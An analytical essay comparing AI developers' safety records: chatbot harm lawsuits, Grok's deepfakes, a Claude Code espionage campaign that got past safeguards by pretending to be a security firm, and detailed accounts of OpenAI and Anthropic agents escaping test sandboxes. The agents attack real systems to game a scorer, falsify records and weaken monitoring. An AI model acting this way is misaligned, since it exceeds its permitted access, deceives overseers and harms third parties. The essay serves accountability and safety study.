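Several families have sued OpenAI over deaths. According to the Future of Life Institute, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. They say internal documents show that OpenAI deliberately removed long-standing safety protocols in the weeks and months before he died. A Texas couple allege that ChatGPT told their 19-year-old son he could safely combine kratom, a herbal drug, with a sedative. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the company has since updated the version he used.

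OpenAI had a public warning, whatever the courts decide about the documents. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become dependent on a chatbot. By Mengesha and colleagues' reading of OpenAI's figures, its models still gave unwanted answers in about 60% of its difficult test conversations about suicide until July 2025. The share fell to about 20% in August and 8% in October. OpenAI could therefore make its default model much safer within a few months, which makes its failure to do so in the previous year harder to excuse.

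Google now faces a similar suit over Gemini. The company says Gemini told the man it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

A shooting in Canada is better evidence of what OpenAI knew. OpenAI's systems flagged an 18-year-old's conversations about gun violence, and twelve employees reportedly saw an imminent risk and recommended telling the police. The company decided the threat was not credible and imminent enough to report, and only banned the account. The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI did not detect. Eight months after the ban, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Sam Altman apologised. OpenAI loosened its criteria for contacting the police and promised Canadian police a direct contact.

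Most people who write about violence never commit any, so a company that reported all of them would seriously harm privacy. But in this case the monitoring worked, and the company had specific advice from its own staff. A less careful developer might never have read the conversations, and so would have avoided blame.

### The flattering model

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, far too agreeable. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In an account of the failure published afterwards, the company admitted that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had released the update anyway because test scores and user trials looked good, and it had no specific test for flattery.

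OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in three days, which is fast, and the published account was unusually frank. OpenAI could act so quickly because it kept the weights on its own servers. But it went back to the previous version, which stayed the default until August, so the withdrawal did not solve the problem with conversations about suicide.

### Grok's posts and images

On 8 July 2025, xAI's Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X. xAI had recently instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company deleted posts and suspended Grok's written replies the same day. Four days later it apologised, blaming an update that had been active for 16 hours. xAI had a clear warning in May, when Grok kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company had blamed that on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised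 more checks. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card the day after the antisemitic posts.

A much larger failure began in late December 2025, when an update let people use Grok to digitally undress real women and children in photographs. Researchers estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children.

On 4 January xAI responded by threatening users who made illegal content. It limited the image tools to paying subscribers, and on 15 January it said it had blocked Grok on X from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Reporters then found that the separate Grok app would still make such images, which people could post on X. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by then, and Britain's media regulator was investigating.

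xAI could easily have foreseen this. Sexual deepfakes were already a familiar abuse, and xAI had offered a "spicy" setting for its image and video tool since the previous August. OpenAI took three days to start withdrawing a model that flattered people too much, while xAI took more than two weeks to produce a partial fix for sexual images of children.

### Meta's rules on minors

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after the reporters asked about them. Staff had written and approved the rules, so the problem was company policy rather than unexpected model behavior.

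In court filings unsealed in January 2026, New Mexico's attorney general alleges that Mark Zuckerberg personally approved giving minors access to romantic and sexual chatbot companions despite repeated warnings from Meta's safety staff. Meta says the state picked its documents selectively. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters that month, about five months after the Reuters story.

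A jury later found that Meta had misled consumers about safety and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. The case was about Meta's platforms as a whole, and Meta had tried to keep AI chatbots out of the trial, so the verdict doesn't settle what Zuckerberg knew about the chatbots.

### The espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. The company concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used the tool to attack about thirty organisations, with little human involvement, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests.

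Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and disclosed the campaign in November. It also said it had improved its detection. Critics objected that the report lacked the technical detail other security teams would need to check it or defend themselves.

Anthropic also had a warning. The misuse report behind Incident 1201, published the month before Anthropic noticed the campaign, described a large-scale extortion operation that used Claude. Anthropic therefore knew that criminals could use Claude to help them hack, and it kept selling Claude without safeguards strong enough to stop a better-resourced group. Anyone who faults OpenAI for missing the warning in Garcia's lawsuit should also fault Anthropic for this.

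### Care, business model and candour

The clearest difference in care is between xAI and the three leading developers. xAI had two public failures in 2025 before the undressing scandal, it first blamed users, and its fix was incomplete. These facts don't depend on how many people use Grok or how much the press dislikes Elon Musk. Meta's rules also look like a failure of care, though its business model encouraged them, since a companion that flirts keeps people on the platform.

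Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI on suicide and self-harm is mostly a matter of business model. The Future of Life Institute's list of major incidents includes no wrongful-death suit over Claude's conversations. But Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers, and fewer lonely teenagers use its chatbot. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, because it has required its users to be adults while OpenAI has accepted them from the age of 13. It would still be a mistake to assume that Claude would have done much better with ChatGPT's users. (The same list includes an alleged role for Claude in a military strike that hit a school, which is a different kind of case.)

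The espionage case mainly shows Anthropic's candour. Without its announcement, the public might never have connected those break-ins with Claude, and Anthropic's record would look cleaner. But OpenAI also regularly publishes reports on misuse, and in September 2026 it disclosed six more incidents involving its own models (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). So candour about misuse doesn't distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI, its most likely successor, though it probably distinguishes both from xAI.

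These records hardly support the replacement argument if the pause is short. People who already use ChatGPT would face the same risks whether or not Anthropic held the technical lead. OpenAI tends to fix problems quickly after the public notices them, which is more worrying for dangers that leave no time for a second attempt, but Anthropic handled Claude Code in much the same way. The argument is much stronger if the successor is xAI, which has repeatedly released products without preventing predictable abuses.

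## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test of their hacking skills. (An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, running commands and using other software.) Nobody had asked for the attack, and OpenAI did not learn of it for about a week. This is the closest public example of the replacement argument's main concern, a developer losing control of its own models, and it happened at the company most likely to take the lead if Anthropic paused.

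### The attack on Hugging Face

The trouble began two months earlier in OpenAI's sandboxes, the virtual computers where it trains and tests agents. Sandboxes are supposed to keep most agents away from the internet and from each other, but many of them shared a store of software packages. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Others found the note and left their own, and by 26 May some agents had used the store to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next security incident did not know how much the agents were communicating.

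OpenAI's technical report describes two more warnings. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents that were using the store as a message board during a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July heavy use by the agents crashed the store, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

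In one of those tests, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which are probably impossible. On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks set up a new message board, and within five days about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it.

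On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login details that users had accidentally exposed online. By the next afternoon about 700 agents were attacking the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and took some private data and four private collections of code. Agents then attacked OpenAI itself, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a group of its research computers.

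An alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably the intruders, and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI already had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning and flags misbehaviour. The company used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI later found that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company had also turned off the safeguards that protect its public products, to measure the models' full capabilities. This is normal in such tests, and Anthropic does it too, but it leaves the sandbox and the monitoring as the main protections.

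### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions.

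The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task. But some had read the published paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

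Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, and then joined it. Of the 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Some agents refused. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did so.

The agents also experimented with falsifying their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The examples the investigators found were small tests meant to deceive the scorer rather than people, but people would have to rely on the same records to find out what an agent had done.

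The investigators' remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response, the earlier training and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They could not question the main model involved, an unreleased research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. OpenAI could also remove non-public information. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from cuts they had noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their editing decisions.

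The investigation is therefore strong evidence about how the agents behaved but weak evidence about how careful OpenAI was. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's care, including the embarrassing decision of 27 June, comes from OpenAI itself. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions the company gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw.

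### What OpenAI changed

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had stopped some of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August, while smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI said the pause had delayed its frontier research at significant cost.

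The company also made its monitoring mandatory whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or testing. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are now expected to pause the activity. New rules specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI made a real sacrifice by delaying its largest training run, which is good evidence of care. But it stopped only after the damage was done, and the delay did not set it back for long, since it had a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, by mid-October.

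It's also unclear how well the new monitoring will work. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's own tests showed Astra's written reasoning can reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning. According to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in October in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

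### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic started checking its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found three incidents the next day. On 27 July it told the affected organisations it could reach, and on 30 July it published an account. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

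In each case Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left the internet open. The three incidents involved different models:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
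- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from it to get further into that company's systems.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

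Anthropic first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation on 9 September after a fuller review, and instead blamed the models' tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing and their willingness to do harm to finish a task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped only by luck, because it continued in most reruns.

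The fuller review added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic had missed it in its first search. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents involved | About 700, working together | One at a time, in seven test runs |
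| Route to the internet | Agents broke out through previously unknown flaws | Developers had left a connection open by mistake |
| Hiding their actions | Some agents falsified records | Anthropic found none |
| Time until the developer knew | About a week | About seven months for the oldest |
| Time from discovery to publication | About two days | Six days for the first three |

OpenAI's incident was much more serious in scale, coordination and deception. But Anthropic took far longer to notice its own, and might not have looked when it did if OpenAI had not disclosed its incident. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated.

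The contrast in coordination may be smaller than it looks. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, linking to a report by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic says the institute reported an incident from its tests of Mythos 5, which Anthropic's review did not cover. This is probably the same incident, in which case Claude agents have also communicated in ways nobody intended.

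METR has since begun its own investigation of Anthropic's incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the periods in question. Anthropic gave broader access than OpenAI did in July, but OpenAI brought in outsiders much sooner after discovering its incident.

### OpenAI's other cases

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most took place in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one of the two newest cases that OpenAI rated critical, a model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical. The automated grader, another AI model, marked some of the resulting answers correct, so the model could have earned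 a reward for the intrusion.

In another case, a model found access to someone's cryptocurrency online and spent some of it to finish a task. In the latest case, from 6 October, a grader tried to file fraudulent reports about its findings.

In the best-known of OpenAI's other incidents, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) dates this to June, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 July, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI did not tell Australia's government until September. Albanese said that no personal information appeared to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese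 reveals* (2026), but complained to Sam Altman about the delay. Officials also added some delay, according to emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may also have been affected.

OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet until outside researchers exposed it. From mid-May, its agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki about coding. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says that OpenAI chose not to disclose the edits because they were similar to cases it had already shared. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face incident as a security breach, to be announced promptly, and the wiki edits as another example of known misbehaviour. The same researchers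 soon found more affected websites, Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September. About a week later, OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework.

So OpenAI's disclosure of the 19 cases was partly openness and partly a response to exposure. The company deserves more credit for the cases nobody else had found, such as the cryptocurrency payment.

### What other developers' silence means

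Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to have published anything comparable. In July, Anthropic urged other labs to search their own tests, but these three have given no public sign of having done so.

Their agents may never have broken into anything, but these incidents are easy to miss. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to search very large numbers of transcripts after the fact. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 runs. If break-ins were equally common and randomly spread at another developer, a check of 1,000 runs would have only about a 4% chance of finding one.

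A developer might also have found incidents and not disclosed them. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover events like these. A company could therefore keep such incidents to itself without breaking those laws.

There is also some reason to doubt that Google's and xAI's agents are better behaved. In Gray Swan's tests in December, their models cheated more often than the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheating on a test is much less serious than breaking into a company, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had started by looking for ways to cheat.

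METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, illustrates how much the public record depends on who publishes. It includes 24 incidents from public documents, and 21 of them come from Anthropic's system cards. The other three come from an OpenAI blog post. Anyone who ranked developers by this list would conclude that Anthropic was seven times as dangerous as OpenAI and that Google was perfectly safe. (Two more incidents came from companies that asked to stay anonymous.)

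### Less careful, or unlucky and more open?

The case that OpenAI was careless rests mainly on the warning signs it saw, which Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff saw the message board in May and again in June, and in July they found that an intruder had taken over the package store. Each time, OpenAI let the tests continue or restarted them within days. It also had a monitor that could have caught the agents but did not use it. It had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and during training it had unintentionally rewarded some of the behaviour that led to the attack. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that some safety experts thought the company might already have crossed the limits in its own safety policy.

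OpenAI's defenders can answer that Anthropic made many of the same mistakes. Anthropic did not check that its tests were cut off from the internet, and it did not monitor them in real time. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* attributes both companies' incidents largely to minor operational errors and tasks that were too difficult. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that many experts questioned both companies' practices. OpenAI may also have been unlucky to have a very persistent model, a test full of impossible tasks and a shared service with unknown flaws at the same time.

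The ignored warnings are the best evidence of a real difference, since Anthropic is not known to have ignored anything similar. But a company that doesn't monitor its tests gets few warnings, and nobody at Anthropic noticed until August that its models had broken into real systems in January.

One large incident is also only limited evidence of carelessness. Suppose a careful developer had a 20% chance of such an incident in a year and a careless one had a 40% chance. Someone who had thought OpenAI equally likely to be careful or careless would put the chance that it was careless at about 67% after the incident. The ignored warnings should raise that figure, and the similar failures at Anthropic should reduce the estimated difference between the two companies. On balance, OpenAI was probably somewhat less careful than Anthropic about containing its agents in mid-2026, though its new controls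 may have closed much of that gap.

OpenAI also did not need to be in the lead for this to happen. The main model in the attack was an unreleased prototype, and Anthropic's models led the public rankings at the time. If Anthropic had paused in June, OpenAI would presumably have run the same tests with the same result. A pause would have prevented some incidents at Anthropic, but it would have made matters worse at OpenAI only if taking the lead made the company more reckless or ambitious.

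Amodei thinks every developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. The advice is sensible because Anthropic's own tests had failed in a similar way, and most other developers have published too little for anyone to know whether theirs have. But it is hard to reconcile with any claim that keeping Anthropic in the lead protects the public from this kind of accident, since it implies that Anthropic can't yet be confident it would have stopped its own agents from attacking Hugging Face.

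## How competition changes a safety-focused developer

The replacement argument assumes that a careful developer stays careful while it competes. Two companies have tested this assumption, OpenAI since 2015 and Anthropic since 2021, and both weakened their main safety promises as competition grew. Their everyday safety practices have weakened less than their promises, and Anthropic has made several choices that lost it money or slowed it down.

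### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the competitive pressure on AI developers as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (full). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

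A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader takes precautions s, the follower can win by taking slightly less than s − Δ, which gives it an expected score of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore stays behind only if

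s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

So the leader takes precautions of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, and any remaining risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e.

As an invented example, suppose full precautions would take six months. A leader two months ahead of a completely hostile rival has time for a third of them, which leaves a 67% risk of disaster. A four-month lead reduces the risk to 33%. If the rival is only half as hostile, a two-month lead reduces the risk to 33% and a four-month lead removes it.

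The risk also depends on the number of teams and what they know. The table gives the average risk if the teams' capabilities are spread at random over a range equal to six months of work.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

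More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are usually closer together. Knowing each other's progress also makes it more dangerous. A team that sees it is slightly behind knows it would win by cutting its precautions a little, so the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead. The AI industry publishes benchmark scores every week, which helps teams see how close they are to their rivals.

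In this result, how careful a leader can be depends on the size of its lead and on how much its rival wants to avoid losing, and hardly at all on the leader's good intentions.

The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real companies release new AI systems every few months and learn from their mistakes. It also assumes that precautions slow a company down, which isn't always true, since businesses will pay for AI systems that behave reliably. It leaves out governments and employees who resign in protest. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a company that was not in the lead.

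It also assumes that every team fears disaster equally, which the replacement argument denies. Under that assumption, if the leader with the two-month lead took full precautions anyway, its hostile rival would win, but with almost two thirds of full precautions, because it would have no reason to cut more than it needed to win. The careful team would lose the race, but the risk would fall from 67% to about 33%. This result holds only against a single rival that takes the danger seriously. A rival that didn't believe in the danger might take no precautions, and several rivals would go on racing each other.

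### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's founders were worried about this kind of race. They set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 so that it would not need to make money for investors. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that the last stage of building AGI could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with any careful project that shared its values and came close to AGI first, and to start assisting that project. A typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

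OpenAI has shown no public sign of invoking this promise. It came closest in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman. Reuters reported that the directors approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that Amodei declined. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Many of those employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. The board had the legal power to put the mission first, but it could not use that power against opposition from the staff and the main investor with so much money at stake.

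By late 2026 the condition in OpenAI's charter was arguably close to being met. Anthropic was narrowly ahead and thought AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. But under the charter OpenAI decides whether the condition is met, and it could reply that it was practically level with Anthropic, or that Anthropic did not share its values. A promise to help a rival is also hardest to keep when the race is close, because each company can still hope to win.

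OpenAI's safety teams did not last long either. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and a small Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

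Testing also got faster. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting only days with new models. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient, which probably explains part of the change.

The company changed its legal form as it needed more money. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit, and in 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation without that limit. The nonprofit kept formal control but only about a quarter of the shares.

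OpenAI's practice suggests that it still cares about safety. Its grade from the Future of Life Institute rose from 1.32 to 2.28 between December 2024 and July 2026. Its safeguards against misuse did as well as Anthropic's in FAR.AI's test, and it delayed its largest training run after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave up commitments that would have required it to lose to competitors, such as its promise to step aside, but it kept or improved many of the safety measures it could take while competing.

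### Anthropic's policy before and after

Anthropic's founders had watched the first part of this from inside OpenAI. As their own safeguard, they adopted a written rule about when to stop. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its abilities outgrew its safety procedures (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz).

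The table compares the last version that contained such a duty with the version that replaced it on 24 February 2026.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | Whenever it lacks adequate safeguards for a dangerous model | If it clearly leads with a "highly capable" model and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained; or if all competitors with such models can make that case and its own protections are weaker |
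| When it can resume | When the safeguards are in place | As before, but in the first case also when it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| If careless rivals are close | It may lower its safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | It has no duty to delay |
| If a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | It must explain in writing how it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No separate threshold |
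| If a rival has a better safeguard | No specific promise | It must try hard to match it if the cost is similar, but need not delay |

Williams and Freund read all of Anthropic's commitments as conditional in principle even before the rewrite. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to cover any developer that had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

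The 2026 version still includes very demanding standards, but only as recommendations for the whole industry. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that even employees with the most access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, and it suggests controls that would bind the chief executive.

The first condition for delay closely resembles the race model's result, in which a leader uses a comfortable lead to work on safety and stops when the lead runs out. Anthropic's policy therefore now describes how a rational competitor would behave in a race, whereas earlier versions were meant to describe how a careful company should behave whatever its competitors did.

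### Did the replacement argument license the change?

Anthropic says it made the change because of competition. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic employee also quoted by thezvi, said the company had misjudged how favourable the environment for policy and coordination would be by 2026, and was looking for the firm commitments that would achieve the most under the actual conditions.

Williams and Freund set out three choices Anthropic faced. It could keep the pledge and pause, in which case it expected to fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the third, but thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals. That criticism seems right, because a minimum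 safety budget would not have required Anthropic to give up the lead.

The critics' main complaint is about trust. They say Anthropic benefited for years from the promise in its old policy, because that promise made people more willing to work for the company and less inclined to oppose it. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a doubter that the conditions for pausing were very clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka nevertheless thinks the policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it. Some critics see a pattern, because they remember employees saying in 2022 that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI at all.

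Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute was harsher and called the change a strategic announcement that the company was open for business. Khlaaf also thinks Anthropic has always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on ordinary errors and misuse.

thezvi made a more important objection for the replacement argument. Under the earlier clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if someone else had already crossed a dangerous threshold, or was about to. Now it may cross the threshold first. The worry is that the carelessness of other companies will become an excuse for going ahead almost regardless of the risk.

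This objection is strong. A less careful company will nearly always be a few months behind, so the argument can justify dropping almost any precaution that slows development. A developer that reasoned this way could become less careful along with its rivals and still be the most careful in the industry. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* describes the resulting cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them again.

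The worse the successor would be, the more the argument can justify. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader defended Anthropic by supposing an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and 60% if anyone else does. With a gap of 20 percentage points, stopping unilaterally would make a good outcome less likely unless the pause removed an enormous amount of risk. But the ratings, safeguard tests and incident records give little support for a gap that large between Anthropic and OpenAI.

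### Who followed whom

Anthropic was the first to write a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards or continue development because its rivals do less.

| Date | Developer | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | May loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
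| February 2025 | Meta | Will stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its use of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its general duty to pause |

The other companies did not necessarily copy Anthropic, although it came first. Meta and Google published their safety frameworks days before the Paris summit of February 2025, the deadline companies had agreed to at the Seoul summit. METR, which helped develop such policies, had already suggested in September 2023 that companies include an exception in case reckless rivals pressed ahead. Each company probably had its own reasons for wanting one.

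Anthropic made its 2026 change after three competitors had added clauses reserving the right to do less, so the influence may have run in both directions. Those clauses gave Anthropic good reason to doubt that anyone else would pause if it did.

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would now use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse for their own. There is little clear sign of this yet. New laws have pushed several developers to publish fuller frameworks, but those laws contain little about when a company must stop, and competition has weakened promises to stop more than any other kind.

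### The threshold that required no pause

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Scientific American, Anthropic had reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems.

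Anthropic had written its policy for this situation, and the policy did not require it to stop. The first condition for delay did not apply, because OpenAI was only two to four months behind. The second did not apply either, because no competitor has publicly made a strong case that the risk from such a model is contained.

A rule that would have been hard to satisfy nine months earlier therefore had no force when the company reached the threshold. This shows that outsiders can't rely on the policy to stop Anthropic in a close race, though it doesn't show that going ahead was wrong. The replacement argument depends most on Anthropic being careful in close races.

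### Dissent inside and outside the company

Some of the evidence about pressure comes from people who felt it. When Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026, he wrote about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September is more useful for comparing companies, because Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

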